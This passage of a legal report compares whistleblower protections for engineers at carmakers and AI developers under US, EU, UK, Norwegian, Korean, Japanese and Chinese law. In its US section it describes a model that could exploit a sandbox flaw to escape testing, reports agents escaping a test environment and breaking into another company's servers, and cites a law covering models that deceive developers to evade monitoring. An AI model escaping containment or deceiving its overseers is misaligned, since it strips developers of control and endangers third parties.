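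It is also uncertain how much the presumption helps workers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023) explains that the worker initially needs to show only that the employer knew of the report and acted against her within 90 days. The employer must then produce evidence of a legitimate reason, and if it does, the worker has to show that the reason is a pretext. In the committee's example, an employer catches a worker stealing the day after she complains. The employer can still fire her because it can easily rebut the presumption.

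The bill's author argued that workers needed this help because the Labor Commissioner had dismissed just over 90 per cent of retaliation claims. The California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents replied that courts already consider timing, and that adverse action within 90 days of a complaint is not always suspicious, for example if the worker got a raise between the two. Figure AI could cite Gruendel's raise to argue that his impact tests angered nobody. He could respond by pointing to the warnings he sent afterwards.

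### Texas

Texas gives private employees much less protection. Its whistleblower statute covers only public employees. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), the Texas Supreme Court created a narrow exception to at-will employment for workers who refuse to commit a crime. The refusal must be the sole reason for the dismissal, so the employer wins if it had any other genuine reason. In 1990, in a case against the *Houston Chronicle*, the same court declined to extend the exception to private employees who report illegal acts by others.

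Medrano, who worked in Houston, therefore depends heavily on federal law. If the van engineer worked in Texas, she could still use the vehicle law, with its 180-day deadline and contributing-factor test. But an engineer in Austin who warned that a warehouse robot could injure customers' staff would have no obvious claim. The robot is neither a vehicle nor a consumer product, section 11(c) might not cover danger to another company's workers, and her employer could lawfully dismiss her for the warning unless a narrower statute applied.

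## What do US laws and bills written for AI add?

Most US whistleblower laws for private employees cover reports that an employer broke the law, but an AI company can create a serious danger without breaking the law. The 13 signatories of a June 2024 open letter asking for a right to warn the public raised this complaint, among others. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the signatories because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

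The Whistleblower Protection Act gives broader protection to federal employees only. It covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not the danger breaks a law. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers, and members of Congress have proposed federal ones.

### A flaw in the test environment

Suppose a researcher at a large AI developer tests how well a new model can break into computers. The model runs in a sealed environment with no internet access, but she finds a flaw in the sealing software that she thinks the model could exploit to get out. Her manager postpones the repair until after the launch. She warns a regulator, and the company fires her. No law required the company to repair the flaw sooner.

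Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. Protection depends heavily on where the employee works and what she thinks the model would do once it got out.

| Law or bill | Status | Does it protect a report of a lawful danger? |
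|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only if the danger is catastrophic and the worker's job is to handle such risks |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | In force, for all industries | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Apparently not |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill introduced in May 2025 | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
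| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Apparently not |

### Whom SB 53 covers

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. xAI had dismissed Devin Kim earlier that month, so the law came too late to protect him.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as those who use, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model. Some duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

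Within these companies, the law's special protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths from the theft of a model or the loss of control over it. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

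The researcher in the example probably qualifies for SB 53's special protection, because testing a model's hacking ability is part of managing these risks. A network engineer who found the same flaw during routine maintenance might not. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, could still protect him, but only if he reported a suspected violation. The section of SB 53 on special protection does not mention contractors.

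### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. For this, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

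- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

A breakout fits the last description, and whatever the model does next may fit the second. The amount of harm is harder to establish. If the model would probably steal only a few passwords before someone noticed, the damage might be far below $1 billion. The researcher would have a better case if her tests showed that the model could shut down hospital or power company computers. She needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but the law does not define how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as "material".

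She may have an easier route under SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law protects covered employees who report a breach of these requirements, however small the danger. If the company promised in its framework to fix containment flaws before further testing, she could report the delay as a violation without estimating how many people might die. A careful lawyer would therefore read the framework before trying to prove that the danger was catastrophic.

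The engineer can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list leaves out California's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report critical safety incidents there. It also leaves out private safety groups such as METR, which would be a problem for the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

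SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

An employee can use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still lack protection if the company identified her. Even an anonymous report may make her easy to identify, for example if it describes a flaw in a test environment that only four people could access.

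Under SB 53, an employee who faces retaliation can sue under the same contributing-factor standard as in the vehicle-defect law. A court can also order relief before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. In deciding, it must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. Pretrial relief may be the most useful remedy in SB 53, because a researcher who returns after three years of litigation may find that the company has already retired the model.

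Under SB 53, a worker who wins a retaliation suit can recover legal fees. The law does not list back pay or damages, but remedies under other state laws remain available. Its civil penalties of up to $1 million apply to failures such as not reporting an incident and do not cover retaliation.

### Did late amendments weaken SB 53?

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The Assembly made major amendments on 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before the governor signed the bill. The California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, was written after those amendments but still described the whistleblower protections as "enhanced".

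Both descriptions can be true because SB 53 protects some reports of dangers that break no law, which section 1102.5 does not, and leaves section 1102.5 in place for everyone else. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) also credited SB 53 with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees their rights.

But the definition of a covered employee is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company's safety team is most likely to find dangerous flaws, but other employees find them too. Shane Jones, who reported flaws in Microsoft's image generator, managed software engineers. A worker with good evidence that a model could kill 50 people should be protected whether or not her job was to look for it.

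From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the reports it has reviewed from covered employees. This will provide the first official figures on the use of SB 53, but they will not show how many of those employees suffered retaliation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version removed the original's protection for employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal to an earlier amendment.

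The final version of New York's act has no whistleblower protection, as Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* notes. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also rules out private lawsuits over violations of the act, so a dismissed worker will not be able to sue under it even after it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York workers have a better option in section 740 of the state's general labor law. The section, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, bars employers from punishing a worker for reporting something she reasonably believes poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger does not have to be illegal, and there is no minimum number of deaths. The law covers former employees and individual contractors as well as current staff.

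If the researcher worked in New York, she would first have to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the flaw. She told her manager, who put off the repair, so she has probably met this condition. She would not have to meet it if the danger were imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that her supervisor already knew about the flaw and would do nothing.

Her main difficulty would be the phrase "public health or safety". A model that broke into a hospital's computers would clearly endanger patients, but one that stole files from another AI company might cause expensive damage without endangering anyone.

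An engineer would have two years to sue under section 740. She could ask a jury for lost pay, and for punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. But the section gives the employer a defence if it acted for reasons other than her report, and it does not explicitly set out a contributing-factor test.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act protects covered employees who disclose activities that violate it, so it probably wouldn't cover the researcher's warning about a lawful danger. The state's older whistleblower law might protect her, because it also covers lawful dangers.

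The Illinois law requires an anonymous channel with monthly updates, as California's SB 53 already does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nevertheless describes the Illinois channel as an improvement on California's protections.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five other senators from both parties introduced this bill as S.1792 on 15 May 2025. The House version is H.R.3460. The office of Democratic co-sponsor Chris Coons (2025) argued that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from going to the government.

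The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, covers far more people than SB 53. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. The employer can be any business that pays them, regardless of its revenue or computing power.

The bill would also cover more than chatbots, because its definition of artificial intelligence includes an "embodied robot". A worker in Robert Gruendel's position at Figure AI could therefore use it. It is less clear whether a Tesla employee could, because the bill excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as map navigation systems, and Tesla could argue that a car with driving software is one of them.

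Workers could report three kinds of problem. The first is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo at OpenAI. The second is a violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI. The third is a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

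Under the bill, workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general or any member of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe has authority to deal with the problem. Like SB 53, the bill does not protect disclosures to journalists or private safety groups. In their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want it to protect public disclosure when other routes have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

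The Institute for Law & AI thinks the bill's most important feature is that it protects reports of dangers that don't involve a violation of the law. How well this protection works depends partly on four disputed words.

### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The AI bill protects a report that someone failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, whereas the federal employees' law protects a report of the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues call the wording about failure to respond unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. They argue that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. An employer could also claim that a cosmetic response was enough.

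This criticism is slightly overstated, because the bill also protects a worker who *reasonably believes* that the conduct she reports is a violation. The researcher would need good reasons to think that postponing the repair was wrong, but she would not have to prove it. Her manager's decision to launch before the repair is one such reason. Her claim would be weaker if he had assigned someone to watch the model around the clock until it was repaired.

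The bill's wording causes a bigger problem when the company has had no time to respond. Suppose an engineer tells her manager about a flaw the day she finds it, and he fires her on the spot. When she reported the flaw, the company had not yet failed to respond. A court might treat the firing as that failure, but the bill protects her for what she reported, and she reported only the flaw. On a strict reading, the bill could therefore leave the first warning unprotected.

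Asking how the company responded makes some sense, because a company should usually have a chance to fix a flaw before an employee reports it to a regulator. But New York's section 740 handles this more carefully. It requires employees to notify the employer only before reporting to a public body, and it makes exceptions for emergencies and likely cover-ups. Congress could copy that rule or delete the words about the company's response.

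### Time limits and double back pay

The bill says that a worker may not sue more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after she knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. Gitau and colleagues describe the limit as six years from the retaliation or three years from when the worker learned the facts, "whichever is later", with a cap of ten years. This description can mislead because the words "whichever is later" do not appear in the bill.

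Suppose the company dismissed the researcher on 1 June 2027 and she understood why that day. Under Gitau and colleagues' reading, she could sue until June 2033. If either limit alone can bar a suit, she could sue only until June 2030. The ten-year cap supports the more generous reading, because it would have no effect if every suit had to be filed within six years of the retaliation.

If she knew only about the six-year period, she could miss a much earlier deadline and lose her claim. Both periods apply only to lawsuits, and she can sue only if she has first complained to the Labor Department and waited 180 days without a final decision. For that complaint, the bill adopts the aviation law's procedure, which gives workers 90 days to file. The bill sets no other deadline for this step, so she would probably have to complain by 30 August 2027.

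If she won, she would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, compensation including legal fees, and twice her lost pay with interest. If she earned $25,000 a month, she would get $600,000 in back pay for a year out of work instead of $300,000. The bill does not specify whether lost pay includes company shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

The bill takes its contributing-factor standard of proof from the aviation law. Gitau and colleagues want to add a 90-day presumption of retaliation, like the one California introduced with SB 497. They would also protect people who help a colleague report, and people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal.

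### Outside evaluators

Some of the people best placed to find a dangerous flaw do not work for the developer. Nonprofits such as METR test models before release, often in partnerships where the developer gives them access but does not pay them. Gitau and colleagues point out that these evaluators may see a developer publish only favourable results, or design a test to understate what a model can do.

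The federal bill would give some protection to an evaluator who works for a nonprofit. It would bar the nonprofit from punishing her for telling Congress about the developer, since the "AI violation" she reports need not be her employer's. But it would not stop the developer from cutting off her access to its models, which could end her project and perhaps her organisation's work with the company.

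Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone a developer has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They cite the history of Sarbanes-Oxley, the fraud law for listed companies. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

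The comparison is useful but imperfect. Reinstatement and back pay suit an employee of a subsidiary who loses her job, but an unpaid evaluator needs her access back, and a court might hesitate to order a company to open an unreleased model to someone it no longer trusts. The developer may also have a good reason to cut her off. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be one, but worry that a company could use those terms against an evaluator who finds something embarrassing.

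A written-agreement test would also leave out independent researchers who probe public models without an invitation. Covering them would be much harder, because a company could not easily tell a researcher from an attacker until it saw what the person did with the results.

### The 2026 defence bill and the Great American AI Act

S.1792 went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced. As of May 2026, the bill tracker BillTrack50 still listed that referral as the latest action.

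In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also credited the amendment with adding contractors, but S.1792 already covered contractors. In August they were still urging Congress to improve the wording. The amendment can become law only if it is in the final defence bill.

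Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act the same month as a discussion draft, a version published for comment before a bill is formally introduced. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought it unlikely to pass the House. In December, Transformer reported that none of the major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI had become law.

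The draft's remedies resemble those in Grassley's bill, including double back pay. But according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft protects employees and contractors who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law", so the researcher's warning about a danger that breaks no law would probably not qualify. The draft would also require large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, so she would again do well to check whether the developer has broken a commitment in its framework.

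The draft could leave some workers worse off. For three years, it would override state laws that target the development of AI models. Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, while preserving general labor protections. New York's section 740 and California's section 1102.5 would therefore presumably survive. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic dangers might be overridden, because it applies only to AI developers. A safety researcher in San Francisco could then lose her right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and gain only a right to report violations of federal law.

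### Trade secrets, security and weak claims

Several business groups, including the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic, which the law regulates, supported it.

AI companies have legitimate reasons to worry about such laws. A report about a flaw in a test environment may describe how a company builds its systems, which would interest competitors. An attacker may also be able to use the report to break in. SB 53 addresses these risks fairly well. It exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires the state to "strongly consider" trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing a report to another part of government.

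The federal bill has no comparable rules for the agencies and members of Congress who would receive reports. It protects only "lawful" acts, so an employee who stole the model's code to support her report could lose protection. She could avoid most of these problems by describing the flaw and its likely effects without attaching the code. But if the regulator cannot judge the danger from her description, someone will have to provide technical details, and Congress could reasonably require a secure way to send them.

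Employers may also fear weak claims. An employee who expects a bad review could send a vague warning about AI risk and later call his dismissal retaliation. Under the federal bill he would need a reasonable belief in a specific danger, so a general fear that AI is moving too fast would not be enough. The company would also have the same-action defence. Still, double back pay would make doubtful cases more expensive to settle, and a company with poor personnel records might have to pay the higher amount.

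The hardest case for employers under SB 53 may be a court order to reinstate a researcher before trial. The company may then have to give her access to its most sensitive systems, even if it suspects her of leaking. It can still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her retaliation claim. But if it accuses her of leaking the same information she gave the regulator, the judge will have to decide whether the alleged leak is unrelated to that claim.

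## What protection do other countries give?

Most other wealthy countries require an employer to have a valid reason for any dismissal, so an engineer who reports a dangerous product starts with more protection there than in the United States. Several also require the employer to prove that it did not retaliate. But many of these laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and they rarely help someone who works in another country.

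### One dismissal under six legal systems

Suppose an engineer tests driver-assistance software for a carmaker. On 11 January 2027 he tells the vehicle regulator that the software often fails to detect pedestrians at night. The company learns of his report and dismisses him on 11 February, citing poor performance.

| Where he works | What he must show | What the company must prove | What he can recover |
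|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | He made a protected report and lost his job | It had justified grounds | Full compensation; national law decides whether he gets his job back |
| United Kingdom | He made a protected report, with some evidence that it was the main reason | Its reason, if he has worked there long enough | Uncapped compensation, and sometimes pay during the case |
| Norway | Facts that suggest retaliation | It did not retaliate | His job, lost income and a further sum for the wrong |
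| South Korea | He made a protected report and lost his job within two years | It had another reason | His job, back pay and up to three times his losses |
| Japan | He made a protected report, and the company dismissed him within a year of learning of it | It had another reason | His job and back pay |
| China | The company dismissed him | It had a ground that the law allows | His job, or double severance pay |

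Criticism of the engineer recorded before January would help the company in all six places. Under the US vehicle-defect law, he would have to show that his report contributed to his dismissal, but a gap of one month between the two is already good evidence. The foreign presumptions of retaliation would help him more if the company waited ten months to dismiss him, because the timing alone would prove little.

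### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, sets minimum standards that every member state must write into its own law. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants, former staff and people who work for suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over a report.

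The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, transport safety, consumer protection and data protection. Its annex lists the rules for approving motor vehicles, so the engineer could report that the pedestrian system does not meet them. He needs reasonable grounds to believe that his information is true and concerns such a breach. The directive generally does not cover a danger that breaks no rule, but it does cover conduct that defeats a rule's "object or the purpose". That might include a carmaker tuning its software to pass the official pedestrian test but ignore people elsewhere.

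Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel. The people who run it must keep the reporter's identity confidential, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. The engineer may also report directly to the authority his country has chosen, without first warning his employer as New York's section 740 usually requires. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

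Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, once an engineer shows that he made a protected report and suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation. The company then has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". The presumption has no time limit, whereas California's lasts for 90 days. The directive also requires interim relief while a case is pending and full compensation for the damage. An employment contract cannot remove these rights, even through an arbitration clause.

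An engineer is not liable for sharing confidential information if he reasonably believed he had to share it to reveal the breach. This protection does not cover a separate crime, such as breaking into a colleague's account to get the test data.

A directive binds governments, so the engineer would have to sue his employer under national law. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the directive for AI workers, found that every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025. But they cite a 2024 European Commission report that found shortcomings in several countries, in the subjects covered and in the protection against retaliation. They list reinstatement and full back pay among the remedies, but this is a little too confident because the directive leaves the form of the remedy to each country.

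### When an EU worker can go public

The directive protects a public disclosure in three main situations:

- The worker reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
- The worker reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
- The worker reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

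If cars with the faulty system are already on the road, the engineer could argue that a pedestrian might die while the regulator studies his report. His argument would be weaker if the software were running only on a test track.

A confidential disclosure to a private safety group fits none of these routes, because the group is not a public authority and a private message does not make the information public. European researchers who shared material with METR, as OpenAI's three dismissed researchers apparently did, could therefore face the same difficulty as their American colleagues.

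### What Article 87 of the AI Act adds

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 87, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act.

Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems. The amended timetable, given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and Article 87 is not among the exceptions.

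The postponement still affects what workers can report. Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring now start in December 2027, and rules for AI built into certain regulated products start in August 2028. Until those dates, a company cannot be in breach of them. But the directive also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", so a worker who reports in November 2027 that her company is about to miss the December deadline might have protection. She would have a harder case if she reported the same gap a year earlier.

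Article 87 probably gives no added protection to the engineer with the pedestrian system. The AI Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety laws, and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, 2026) moves machinery into the same group. Only a few of the act's articles apply to high-risk AI in these products, and Article 87 is not one of them. The engineer, or a colleague who works on factory robots, would have to rely on the vehicle and product safety rules that the directive already covered.

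Staff at companies that make general-purpose AI models gain more protection. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a model posing systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, in breach of Article 55 of the AI Act. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo at OpenAI raised a similar problem, but he worked in the United States and wrote it before the act existed.

It is less clear whether the article protects warnings about unreleased models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Koivula and Koch are also unsure whether the law would protect reports of risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. A researcher who finds that an unreleased model can escape its test environment might therefore have no breach of the AI Act to report. To be protected,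 she would have to rely on another EU rule, perhaps on network security, or on national law that goes further than the directive.

### Protection before August 2026

Before Article 87 of the AI Act applied, a worker who reported a breach of the Act had no guaranteed protection. The European Commission, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, warned that an employer could retaliate against someone who broke a nondisclosure agreement to make such a report.

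But the same facts could also breach an older law. For example, if a chatbot leaked users' medical details, an employee could report a breach of data protection law, which the directive already covered. The engineer's report about pedestrians would also have qualified through the vehicle rules.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the AI Act was a product safety law, so the directive already covered it. This argument is clever but doubtful, because the directive's annex lists particular product safety laws and the AI Act did not exist when the EU wrote the list. Article 87 would also have been largely unnecessary if the directive had already covered the act.

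### The AI Office's reporting channel

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises makers of general-purpose AI models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to these companies can send a report and documents in any official EU language without giving their names. They can then answer the office's questions anonymously through a secure inbox.

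The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within 14 whether the case falls within its powers (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). It promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI says that three staff members receive the reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying details with anyone outside. AIWI considers these promises strong but says it cannot verify them in practice. It also gave the office limited advice on the channel's policies, so its praise is not fully independent.

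A report to the AI Office can bring the same legal protection as a report to a national authority, because the directive treats reports to EU bodies the same way. Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, but they wrote before the AI Office's channel opened. A national authority may still be the better choice when the breach concerns a different law. The engineer with the pedestrian system should use one, since the AI Office does not supervise AI in cars.

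The details of an anonymous report may reveal who sent it, as with SB 53's anonymous channel. The directive still protects anonymous reporters if their employer later identifies them.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has left the EU and never had to adopt the directive. Its main law is the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996. A report qualifies if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several problems, including that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The danger does not have to break any law, which solves the problem raised by the signatories of the American right-to-warn letter, at least where the danger is to health or safety.

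The engineer would have to report to a regulator that the government has listed for the subject. He must also reasonably believe that what he says is substantially true, which is a stricter test than for a report to his own employer. Any contract clause that would prevent him from making a protected disclosure is void.

In the UK, an engineer who is dismissed after reporting a defect wins his claim if the report was the only or principal reason for the dismissal. The law does not presume retaliation. If he has worked there long enough to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim (two years, falling to six months in January 2027), the company must prove its reason. If the tribunal rejects that reason, it will often conclude that the report was the real one, but it does not have to. An engineer with less service must prove that the report was the only or principal reason.

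The UK's principal-reason test for dismissal is harder to meet than the contributing-factor standard in the US vehicle law. An engineer dismissed mainly for missed deadlines and partly for reporting a defect would lose a whistleblowing claim in the UK but might win one in the US. UK law is more generous for harm short of dismissal, such as a lost bonus. The employer must show why it acted, and the worker wins if the report materially influenced the decision.

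The UK's most unusual remedy is interim relief. The engineer has seven days after his dismissal, until 18 February, to ask a tribunal for it. If the tribunal thinks he is likely to win and the company refuses to take him back, the tribunal can order the company to keep paying him until the case ends. At £5,000 a month, he would receive £75,000 over a 15-month case, and he would not normally have to repay it if he lost. But he has to find a lawyer and assemble good evidence within a week of losing his job, and tribunals interpret "likely" strictly.

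Parliament has changed the law several times. Since 2013 the law has protected a report only if it is in the public interest, and a worker who reports in bad faith can still win but may lose up to a quarter of the compensation. The law still leaves out most job applicants and people who are genuinely self-employed, though the EU directive covers both. An independent consultant who tested the pedestrian system might therefore have no claim.

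### Norway

Norway is outside the EU and has its own rules in chapter 2A of the Working Environment Act. Employees may report "censurable conditions", which include breaches of law, the company's written ethical guidelines or widely shared ethical norms. The act gives danger to life or health as an example. The engineer could therefore report the missed pedestrians even if the system met every technical standard.

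The engineer can always report to a public authority. He can go to the press only if he has reasonable grounds for what he says, the matter is of public interest, and he has first told his employer or has reason to think that doing so would be inappropriate.

If he presents facts that give reason to believe the company retaliated, such as the one-month gap, the company has to prove that it didn't. He can recover his financial losses and a further sum for the wrong itself, even if the company was not at fault. These sums can be modest, as they were in Lukasz Krupski's two wins against Tesla. A court can also declare the dismissal invalid. In an ordinary dismissal with notice, he can usually stay in his job during negotiations and at least the first stage of a court case, which may be worth more to him than damages years later.

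### South Korea

South Korea's Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act of 2011 protects people who report conduct that harms public health, safety, the environment or consumers. The conduct must breach one of several hundred listed laws, including the law on motor vehicles. An engineer would have a good case if the company knew about a fault and failed to report or repair it, but a weaker one if the software merely performed worse than the engineer thought it should.

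South Korea's whistleblower protection act presumes that a dismissal within two years of a report is retaliation. Without suing, the engineer can ask the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission to order the company to reinstate him and pay his lost wages. If he does sue, a court can award up to three times his losses. A manager who dismisses someone for a protected report can also go to prison.

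Kim Gwang-ho's case closely resembles the example. Kim, an engineer at Hyundai, told South Korean and US regulators in 2016 about defects in the company's cars. Hyundai dismissed him and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In 2017 the commission ordered the company to reinstate him.

### Japan

Japan strengthened its Whistleblower Protection Act in June 2025. The changes took effect on 1 December 2026, the date Baker McKenzie (2026) had given companies in April. The company dismissed the engineer in February 2027, so the engineer could use the new rules.

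Legal 500's *Changes to Whistleblower Protection Act Approved* explains that the act already made a retaliatory dismissal invalid, but the worker had to prove that the report was the reason. The amended act presumes that the report was the reason for any dismissal or disciplinary action within one year of it. When a worker reports to a regulator, the year starts when the employer learns of the report. If the company cannot give another convincing reason for the dismissal, the engineer is still legally its employee and can claim unpaid wages.

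The presumption does not cover every kind of retaliation. The act also forbids transfers and other unfavourable treatment, but a worker transferred to a warehouse would still have to prove that the move was retaliation. An employer that wanted to get rid of an engineer quietly might therefore prefer a transfer.

Japan also made retaliatory dismissal and discipline a crime. DLA Piper's *Amendments to the Whistleblower law in Japan create new obligations* lists the penalties as imprisonment or a fine of 300,000 yen for individuals, and a fine of up to 30 million yen for companies. The maximum company fine, roughly $200,000, is small for a large carmaker, but a manager may worry about a criminal record. Prosecutors would have to prove the motive, because the presumption applies only to civil claims.

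The amendments extend protection to freelancers, forbid employers from trying to identify a whistleblower without good reason, and void agreements that obstruct lawful reports. But as in South Korea, the report must concern a breach of a listed law. The engineer would have to connect the missed pedestrians to an offence, for example under vehicle safety and recall rules.

### China

China has no general whistleblower law for private employees, so the engineer would mainly rely on ordinary employment law. The Labour Contract Law allows dismissal only on listed grounds, such as serious misconduct or continued inability to do the job after training or a transfer. In a dispute, the company must prove the ground it relied on, so the engineer could win without mentioning the report.

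In China, an engineer who was unlawfully dismissed can ask for his job back or take double severance pay. Ordinary severance is one month's wages for each year of service, with a ceiling for high earners. An engineer who earned 30,000 yuan a month, below the ceiling, would receive 240,000 yuan after four years at the company. This is only eight months' pay, and the amount is the same whether the company dismissed him for reporting a deadly fault or as part of a badly handled restructuring.

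Some narrower Chinese rules may help an engineer who reports a defect. The Work Safety Law forbids employers to punish staff who report workplace dangers, and the car recall regulations let anyone report a suspected defect. The government also offers rewards to insiders who report serious violations to market regulators. But the Work Safety Law does not clearly cover danger to pedestrians, and the right to report a defect does not by itself protect the engineer's job. The engineer would also risk prosecution for taking files that the authorities regarded as trade secrets or state secrets.

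### When the company and the worker are in different countries

If an American company employs the engineer in Munich under a contract governed by California law, he can still rely on German whistleblower protection. Under EU rules on employment contracts, a choice of foreign law cannot remove the mandatory protection of the country where the employee normally works, and he can sue his employer there. Koivula and Koch reach the same conclusion about people who work in the EU under foreign contracts. They add that someone outside the EU with an EU employment contract is also protected, which could help an engineer a German carmaker sends to Texas.

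An American company with only 12 employees in Munich may not need an internal reporting channel in Germany. Its engineers still have protection from retaliation, because the 50-worker threshold applies only to the duty to create a channel. Collecting compensation could be harder if the company has no European subsidiary or assets.

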